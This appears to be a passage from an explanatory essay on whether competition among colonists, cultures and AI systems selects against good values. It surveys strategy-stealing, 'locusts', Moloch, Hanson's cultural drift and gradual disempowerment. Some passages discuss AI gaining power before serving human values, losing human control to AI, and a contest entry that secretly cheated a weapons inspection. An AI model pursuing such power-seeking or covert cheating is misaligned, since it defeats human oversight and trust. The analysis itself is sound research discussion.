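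Christiano gave eleven ways in which the assumption might fail. He thought the most important was that people might be able to build clever AIs but not ones that share human aims. Humans also need food, air and safety, so an enemy can threaten them with an engineered plague that would not harm a machine. It may be easier to persuade people of some aims than others. People also use resources for the present instead of for long-run influence. If an AI with 1% of resources put everything into long-run influence and humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AI would end up with roughly a tenth of the influence instead of a hundredth.

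He judged that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to start from. He also pointed out that a majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. In space, though, a majority that waits may lose this option, because a fleet that left a thousand years ago would be hard to stop.

He was less worried about speed than Hanson. Settling space sooner gives access to more resources, but the relevant astronomical events take billions of years, while present decisions shift the start of settlement by decades. This is a reason not to rush the first launch, but it leaves open what happens among fleets already on their way.

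### Locusts

Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) distinguishes two problems that writers on competition often treat as one. In the first, every party regrets the race. For example, two civilizations might burn stars to outrun each other, though both would prefer to go slower and keep the stars. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about such races, because everyone gains from an agreement and better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

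Carlsmith uses "locusts" to mean agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose a fleet reaches a new galaxy and could burn it all to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would object, because nothing would be left to make paperclips from, and would sign a treaty against it. A locust would refuse the treaty because it wants to burn the galaxy. Carlsmith compared bargaining with locusts to cooperating with a program that always defects.

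Good agents might lose to other rivals for reasons unrelated to burning stars. They may refuse to lie or steal, or the most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny. Agents that don't consider whether their strategy is wrong also save time.

He also tried to be fair to the locusts. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so their world would contain intelligence, and perhaps consciousness if any mind that can model itself is conscious. Their world might also be varied and changeable, like an ecosystem. He still thought it plausible that such a future would be very bad, and that the best futures would need limits on locust-like competitors. Those limits frightened him too, and he compared imposing them to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him.

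### How much would a race burn?

In 2026 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* that strategy-stealing fails even for people who care only about outcomes. He describes a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if A wins, 2 if B wins, and nothing if both lose. B gets 3 if B wins and nothing otherwise.

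Players A and B each value winning at 3. A values a win by B at 2, B values a win by A at 0, and both get 0 if they both lose. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and if B also passes, each has an even chance of winning. B would press, since pressing is worth 1.8 (60% of 3) and passing only 1.5. For A, passing is therefore worth 1.2 (60% of 2), pressing 1.8, and surrendering 2, so A surrenders even though both players had the same button. B wins without taking any risk because A cares what happens to the world if B wins, while B does not care what happens if A wins.

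Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had named as relying on the assumption, replied that such cases matter less in the long run. He thought that if people can make AIs share their aims, what remains to divide is mainly the long-run stock of resources, so most of one side's gain is the other's loss. Dai replied, citing Hanson's paper, that if colonists burn resources to win a larger share, the total shrinks, much as overgrazing ruins a common pasture.

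Greenblatt doubted that burning more resources would gain much. He thought a tiny fraction of resources could send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed. Dai posted an AI-written argument that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light. Another commenter replied that this was not quantitative enough, because once a probe's speed has enough nines (as in 99.99% of light speed), adding another saves hardly any time. Both points are correct, as the figures for a trip of 100 light-years show.

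| Probe's speed, as a share of light speed | Arrives after light by | Energy of motion, in multiples of the energy in the probe's own mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 years | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 year | 6.1 |
| 0.999 | 5 weeks | 21 |
| 0.9999 | 4 days | 70 |

Each extra nine in the probe's speed, as a fraction of light speed, cuts the delay tenfold and takes roughly three times as much energy. Even the fastest probe in the table needs little energy compared with what a star gives off. A one-tonne probe at 0.9999 of light speed carries as much energy as the Sun emits in about sixteen millionths of a second. If it also had to carry perfectly efficient fuel for stopping, the launch would take about two thousandths of a second of the Sun's output. Real engines would waste much of the energy, but a star gives off enough to cover a great deal of waste.

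Dai accepted that the argument about speed was inconclusive and turned to the number of ships. In his second model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each spends part of its half, and the second galaxy is split in proportion to what they spend. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of a galaxy, half of what it started with. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed not to compete.

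The model assumes that if a player doubles the resources it uses against a fixed rival, its share rises from a half to two thirds. If doubling raised the share only to about 52%, each player would use up 5% of its starting resources instead of 50%. The disagreement therefore depends on how much extra ships help, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

In the same model, suppose one player is a locust that cares only about winning the second galaxy and spends everything it has. The other player's best reply is to spend about a fifth of a galaxy, which wins 29% of the prize and leaves it with a total of 0.59 of a galaxy. Carlsmith's claim that bargaining fails is slightly too strong here, because the other player could concede three quarters of the second galaxy to end the contest, and both would do better than by racing. But the locust would get three quarters where a fellow racer would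 get half, and it would still burn its stars.

Another commenter, apparently the philosopher Toby Ord, wrote that after looking into the question he had lowered his confidence that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy to about 30%. He said that Hanson's papers never estimate the fraction lost and are consistent with a loss of less than a millionth. Colonists might use most of the starlight given off during the race, but that is a tiny part of the energy the stars hold. A star like the Sun that gave the race all its light for 100,000 years would use less than a hundred-millionth of its mass. Hanson's own prediction of large unused resources behind the front also suggests a small loss, despite the title of his paper. Ord thought that a wasteful race was still plausible, for instance if colonists sent ever more ships to fight over each system, and that nobody yet had strong arguments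 either way.

### Where the locusts would come from

Selection can favour locusts only if somebody launches some or some arise on the way. Hanson's 1998 model assumes that colonists' values are diverse or changeable enough for this to happen, and that colonies are free enough to act on them. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) examines when these assumptions would hold. While the region near Earth is still growing or innovating fast, richer and better-equipped fleets can overtake any group that breaks the rules. As growth slows, reprisals get harder, because everyone has the same technology and a fast fleet with a head start stays out of reach. Once enough varied colonists are far enough away, no central power can influence the frontier.

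A strong government could prevent this by giving every colonist nearly the same character and making sure it never changed, which would be a case of Bostrom's singleton. If those colonists wanted to expand slowly, they would. Hanson claimed only that his assumptions, taken together, had at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants, though others often use his argument as a forecast.

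Colonists who did not start out as locusts could also become locusts. Carlsmith suspected a steady pull toward this, since an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may compete better than one that values it as a means. But probes, like uploads, could check their copies for errors, as Shulman had noted. The number of generations also matters. In the earlier example, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes about 1,400 hops of 70 light-years. Ord thought that colonists could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would be more efficient. New variants would then have almost no time to arise and spread, and the colonists would have roughly the values their launchers gave them. Travel between galaxies allows more selection. Hanson's 2008 chapter rules out reliable single voyages of a million light-years.

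When a listener asked whether failures of the strategy-stealing assumption might hurt bad agents as often as good ones, Carlsmith admitted that his method was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick whichever rival had an advantage over good values. The assumption that no possible set of values has an advantage over one's own is very strong, and exceptions are easy to invent. He took some hope from the possibility that the worst exceptions might never arise in real competition. Greenblatt likewise thought strongly locust-like values unlikely.

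### Defence and attack

The remaining question is whether colonists who stop to use their stars can keep them. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space, in most respects, at perhaps 80%. The commenter's reasoning was that distances are huge and timely attacks take a lot of resources, so whoever reaches a star first could protect it with a small part of its resources. On that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith was struck by how often people tell him they are confident that defence has the advantage. If they are wrong, settlers would need growing arsenals, and a treaty would not help against rivals who enjoy building weapons.

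The same commenter raised a serious problem with his own view. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge a missile, so settlers might have to choose between using a star efficiently and being able to defend it.

Strong defence also does less to stop a race than the estimate of 80% suggests. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that even moderately developed oases can fend off invaders using few resources, and it still predicts a frontier with almost no luxuries. Getting to a star first is worth more if its owner can hold it forever, so each side still has reason to race for a larger share.

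Locusts could also cause a worse result by coming back for stars that others already hold, but only if defence is weak. Good colonists would then suffer an absolute loss, however well they had raced. Shulman thought that the need for defence might spoil very long plans, such as drawing energy from a star slowly over trillions of years, when low temperatures would let the same energy do more computing. Settlers under threat could still use their resources quickly.

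Some attacks would gain nobody any territory. One example is triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The commenter who favoured defence put the chance that agents in our universe could cause it at about 40%, based on reports from the best-informed people he had heard from. If they could, a group with few resources could threaten everyone else. Christiano had described such a threat on a smaller scale, in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% cannot copy the threat because they would not want to carry it out.

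## Arguments that mix the currencies or name none

In each argument so far, the measure of fitness is children, profit, wealth, copies, or how far a line of colonies has spread. Other writers switch between several of these within one argument, or refer only to what "wins".

### Fourteen examples

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay that later writers on value erosion often cite. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem to describe the pressure to give up what one cares about in order to compete. His examples below include traps, in which all the competitors would rather that everyone stopped, and selection, in which one type displaces another.

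| Example | What competes | What it competes for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two prisoners | A shorter sentence | Trap |
| Auction in which losing bidders also pay | Bidders | A banknote | Trap |
| Fish farms that pollute a lake | Farm owners | Profit | Trap |
| Rats on a crowded island | Sects of rats | Surviving young | Mostly selection |
| Sweatshops | Clothing firms | Profit | Both |
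| Families who need two incomes | Households | A house near a good school | Trap |
| Spread of farming | Peoples | Land | Mostly selection |
| Arms races | Countries | Safety from invasion | Trap |
| Cancer | Lines of cells | Copies | Selection |
| Tax cuts to attract business | Governments | Firms and revenue | Both |
| University degrees | Students | Jobs | Trap |
| Unreliable research methods | Scientists and journals | Striking results | Trap |
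| Subsidies to corporations | Officials | Donations and votes | Both |
| The US Congress | Representatives | Votes at home | Trap |

No single currency covers this list, because there is no way to convert a tumour's copies into a politician's votes. Alexander links the examples by describing a competition "optimizing for X", in which some competitors sacrifice another value to get more X. But X stands for something different in nearly every example, so anyone making one of these arguments still has to specify it.

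He adds that those who refuse the sacrifice die out, and that everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before. These statements fit different examples. Countries in an arms race may end up as safe as they started but poorer, and none has to disappear. On the island, rats who gave up art to search for food have replaced those who kept making art.

The lake is an example of a trap. A thousand farms would each earn $1,000 a month without pollution, but each farm without a filter costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone uses one, each farm earns $700, and if nobody does, each earns nothing. But an owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1. A pact can help even if many farms don't join. If 400 farms sign, they earn $100 each and the other 600 earn $400 each. All the farms earn more than they would with no pact,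 but those that stay out earn more than those that join.

Real communities have solved such problems. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, adds an example from business. PayPal's staff were working hundred-hour weeks to defeat a rival payments company, X.com, until the two companies agreed to merge on equal terms in 2000.

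The same reply discusses Alexander's imaginary country where everyone endures eight hours of electric shocks a day because they expect to be killed if they stop. According to the reply, somebody would eventually tell her family that the rule was absurd, they would agree, and word would spread from one trusted group to the next.

Agreement works in these cases because everybody wants the same change. But the rats who gave up art do not miss it, so a treaty to bring it back offers them nothing. They and the artists would, however, all be better off if everyone ate fewer nuts. Dividing the island into private plots, as the reply suggests, could protect the artists without the others' consent if neighbours respected the boundaries.

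In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi summarizes all fourteen examples as bad equilibria, meaning situations that nobody can improve by changing only their own behaviour. That describes the lake well but not cancer, because cells have no wishes to frustrate. Carlsmith complains that the essay does not adequately distinguish competition that everyone regrets from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage.

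### The charge of emptiness

An argument without a stated currency for fitness may be empty. Critics have often made this charge against Darwin's theory. If "the fittest" means whichever organisms survive, then "the fittest survive" means only that survivors survive. The philosopher Karl Popper called the theory almost a tautology in the 1970s but later withdrew the charge.

Philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty's 1979 propensity interpretation avoids circularity by defining fitness as expected success, but it does not explain why one animal has better prospects than another. Similarly, calling a value "uncompetitive" because its holders tend to lose does not explain why they lose. Molière mocked doctors for this kind of explanation when they said that opium makes people sleep because it has a power to cause sleep.

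Biologists supply the missing explanation from evidence other than survival. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell reasoned that birds would eat more pale moths than dark ones on soot-blackened trees because the pale ones were easier to see. He released marked moths in a polluted wood near Birmingham and recaptured a smaller share of the pale ones than of the dark ones. He had predicted this from the moths' visibility before he counted the survivors, and the count could have proved him wrong.

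An argument about values needs a currency, a cause and a result that might not happen. "Generous bakeries will sell a smaller share of the city's bread in fifty years, because they have less profit to reinvest" includes all three. No result could refute "Less competitive values will disappear", because its defender can choose the currency afterwards. The defender can say that a strict religious group won on births if it outnumbers its neighbours, or that the neighbours won on wealth if they own more.

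### Hanson's cultures

Robin Hanson has used several currencies of fitness. In his work on space, the winners are the fastest colonists, and in his upload economy, they are the minds that lenders find profitable to copy. In 2021 he predicted minds that knowingly want descendants. Since 2024 he has written mainly about whole cultures, which he judges by whether their habits are adaptive, meaning roughly that the habits help the culture last and grow.

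Hanson thinks cultures stay adaptive only if there are many of them, the badly adapted ones fail, and habits and surroundings change slowly enough for selection to keep up. He argues that all of these conditions have weakened over the past few centuries, because separate cultures have merged, peace and wealth allow bad habits to survive, and activists change shared norms quickly. Norms then wander, much as errors build up in a gene that is no longer under selection. He calls this cultural drift, and the main symptom he cites is falling fertility.

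In his history, war drove most cultural change among farming peoples, and capitalism drove it in the industrial era. Competition between nations grew stronger around 1900, he says, but since the Second World War a fast-changing shared culture has restrained both nations and markets. He expects either that markets will eventually take over more of life or that insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, will replace the societies around them. He suggests remedies such as governments run for profit and investors who pay parents to raise children who will earn a lot.

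Hanson sees competition as the cure, whereas Bostrom wanted a world order that could restrain it. Hanson replies that today's values are themselves drifting, so a government would have little reason to think them worth protecting from competition. If people want to preserve something unusual about the present, such as open inquiry, he thinks they should make it part of a culture that can compete.

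He also argues that selection has always been strongest in areas of life that people call evil, such as war and covert politics. A reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if evil traits are adaptive. One answer is that armies and political factions compete as groups, and a group whose members betray one another usually loses.

Falling fertility and falling competitiveness are different failures. South Korean women had an average of 0.72 children in 2023. At that rate, a hundred people have 36 children and about 13 grandchildren, yet the country remains one of the world's leading exporters of computer chips. The Amish have large families, but they refuse military service and rely on the United States to defend them.

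A culture can grow even while its members fail to replace themselves. Suppose a city and a group of villages each hold a million people. Each city dweller leaves 0.7 successors and each villager 1.5, but a third of the villagers' children move to the city and adopt its ways. The villages stay at a million and the city grows towards 1.67 million. If the villages kept all their children, the city would shrink to under 3% of its size in ten generations. London grew through migration like this between 1650 and 1750, when its burials outnumbered its baptisms.

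Low fertility makes a culture less competitive if fewer births mean fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines replaced all three, that link would weaken. Hanson thinks human-level AI would not by itself stop cultural drift, but that the transition might be quicker and less painful because companies own and shape the AIs.

### Four lineages

A toy comparison shows how much depends on such links. Four lineages start with 100 people, one valley and the same fortune each.

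- **Parents** double in number every 25 years and use up half their fortune doing it.
- **Savers** shrink by a tenth every 25 years and increase their fortune by 3% a year.
- **Copiers** keep their number and fortune steady, and rent out a million software copies of themselves for exactly what the copies cost to run.
- **Movers** spend everything on expansion. Every 50 years each settlement founds another of 100 people in an empty valley.

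After 200 years they compare as follows, with wealth in multiples of the starting fortune.

| Lineage | People | Wealth | Copies | Valleys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 25,600 (1st) | 0.5 (3rd) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 1 (joint 2nd) |
| Savers | 43 (4th) | 369 (1st) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 1 (joint 2nd) |
| Copiers | 100 (3rd) | 1 (2nd) | 1 million (1st) | 1 (joint 2nd) |
| Movers | 1,600 (2nd) | 0 (4th) | 0 (joint 2nd) | 16 (1st) |

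Each lineage leads on one of the four measures, but the Savers are best placed to lead on all of them, because they can spend their money on the other three. Suppose a valley costs 2 starting fortunes, raising a child costs 0.005, and the hardware for one copy costs 0.0001. The Savers could then buy nine of the Movers' valleys for 18, raise 25,600 children for 128, and set up slightly more than a million copies for about 100. They would still have 123 left and would lead on every measure, if we ignore the years the children take to grow up.

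The purchases require conditions that don't follow from the table. The Movers must be willing to sell, and somebody must enforce the sale. The law must allow unlimited copying. Forty-three people cannot raise 25,600 children, so strangers would have to, and the children might grow up with the strangers' habits. Above all, the Savers must want to spend two thirds of their fortune this way. If they had wanted to, they would probably have started earlier and never become so rich.

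The other lineages need different conversions. If the Movers filled their valleys as densely as the Parents fill theirs, they would number 409,600, and rents might make them rich. The Parents need wages high enough to save from, or enough votes to tax everyone else. The Copiers are worst placed, because each copy earns only what it costs. Their numbers would bring them wealth or land only if copies could vote or take over the machines they run on.

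### Competitiveness without a single scale

When a listener asked about locusts that weren't very intelligent, Carlsmith answered that competitiveness has no single metric. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. Competition can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The lineages could easily form a loop. Suppose the Savers can buy out the Movers, the Copiers can outvote the Savers and tax their fortune away, and the Movers control the rivers that power the Copiers' machines. The winner then depends on which of these happens first. If the Savers buy out the Movers first, nobody remains to cut off the Copiers' power, and the Copiers win. If the Copiers tax away the Savers' fortune first, the Movers win. If the Movers shut down the Copiers first, the Savers win.

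Biologists have found such a loop among side-blotched lizards in California. Orange-throated males seize territory from blue-throated ones. Blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, which try to sneak in. Yellow-throated males succeed against orange-throated ones, whose territories are too large to guard. Each type becomes common in turn, and none takes over permanently. If values were related in this way, we could not use the claim that "competition favours the most competitive values" to identify a winner.

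### Whether values and competition will come apart

Some writers on AI expect competition to stop shaping values. This could happen if one AI system became so powerful that it had no rivals, or if AI systems became so good at building successors with the same values that the existing mix of values would last. An essay posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum argues that competition has at least a 30% chance of continuing to shape values indefinitely.

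The essay starts from the strategy-stealing reply, that a far-sighted agent can copy a ruthless rival now and act on its own values later. It argues that this agent is still at a hidden disadvantage, because caring about the distant future means making sure that its successors share its values, while an agent content for any successor to hold power can skip those checks. For example, parent countries whose colonies broke away have been very influential, and a country that founded only colonies it could control might have had less effect on the world.

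The essay defines "autopoietic" agents as those whose actions increase the expected number and influence of beings similar to themselves. It says that the most effective of them will control the future "basically by definition", which is true but means that the claim predicts nothing. The definition also combines number with influence, although the two ranked the four lineages differently, and it doesn't specify how similar a successor has to be.

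Which line is fitter can depend on whether fitness counts all descendants or only those that keep the founder's values. Suppose a careful line checks every successor and so grows 1% less per generation than a careless line, whose successors each have a 5% chance of losing the original value. After fifty generations, the careless line has 1.65 times as many members, but only 8% of them still hold the value. The careful line therefore has almost eight times as many members who hold it.

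The essay allows for this by predicting that selection will favour some middle degree of faithfulness, since agents who build successors like themselves have more successors like themselves. Checking a successor's values should also take almost no resources when the successor is an exact copy. The resources needed matter mainly when agents design new kinds of successor whose values nobody can know without checking.

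If competition continues, the author thinks that plans for an AI to gather power first and serve human values later will fail, because the AI's values would have to last through enormous changes. An AI that wanted only paperclips would fail for the same reason. The author guesses that a future run by whatever AIs emerged would be worth about a tenth of one run by humans. Competition would not erase all history, though, since animals still have body plans that are hundreds of millions of years old.

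### When humanity chooses its future

Assadi avoids choosing a currency by defining the outcome. In an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition depends on what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began, so such a future might still be good.

If nothing except world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage could prevent an evolutionary future, its probability is at least

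P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these at 60%, 50% and 50% should give an evolutionary future at least a 15% chance, provided that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. To bring the bound below 1%, they would have to put each at about 20%. Assadi wants to show how confident a person must be to dismiss the possibility.

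The bound depends on the assumption that nothing else would help, which may be too strong. If agents could match their rivals' strategies while keeping their own values, the result might resemble a bargain among today's actors, and Assadi counts a bargain as a choice.

How well each condition works also depends on the currency. A world government could in principle limit births, profits and fleets. Strong defence protects land. Some Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers because farming peoples could not reach them by sea, and Assadi treats this isolation as equivalent to a strong defence. But defence does not stop children from leaving, and a well-defended community with one child per couple would still halve in every generation.

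Rivals might coordinate better if they could build machines to enforce their treaties, but Assadi gives a reason for caution. A 2015 programming contest asked for code that would appear to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear weapon, but would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program passed expert inspection and could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead.

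### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, follows competition through the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot work without people. Firms need workers, ideas need human minds to carry them, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill these roles, the systems may keep running while people gradually lose influence over them, even if no AI plots against anyone.

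The competitors may be firms, ideas or states. Firms that replace workers with cheaper AI can undercut those that do not. Songs, beliefs and slogans compete for attention and repetition. When an idea ruins its believers, that harm has usually limited its spread, but it would not limit an idea that AI systems write and pass on to one another. States compete for security and revenue, and a government that can tax AI companies and police its streets with machines needs its citizens' consent less.

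Kulveit and colleagues need no common currency to claim that people could lose influence in each system separately, but their further claim that the losses reinforce one another depends on one currency being convertible into another. Companies, for example, can turn profits into lobbying and control of the media, which could make it harder for people to correct the economy by voting.

Such conversions are common but don't always happen. The paper draws a comparison with states that rely on oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but its institutions were already strong when the oil was found, and it has remained a democracy.

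Carlsmith separates whether human labour stays competitive from whether human values keep their influence. When a mother hires a guard to protect her children, she supplies the values and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith thinks human labour will almost certainly become uncompetitive with advanced AI, but human values could still direct the AI's labour, as the mother's values direct the guard's. He thinks the clearest way to put the concern behind *Gradual Disempowerment* is that human values might still lose influence even if AI systems did what people wanted, because some values make it harder to compete than others do.
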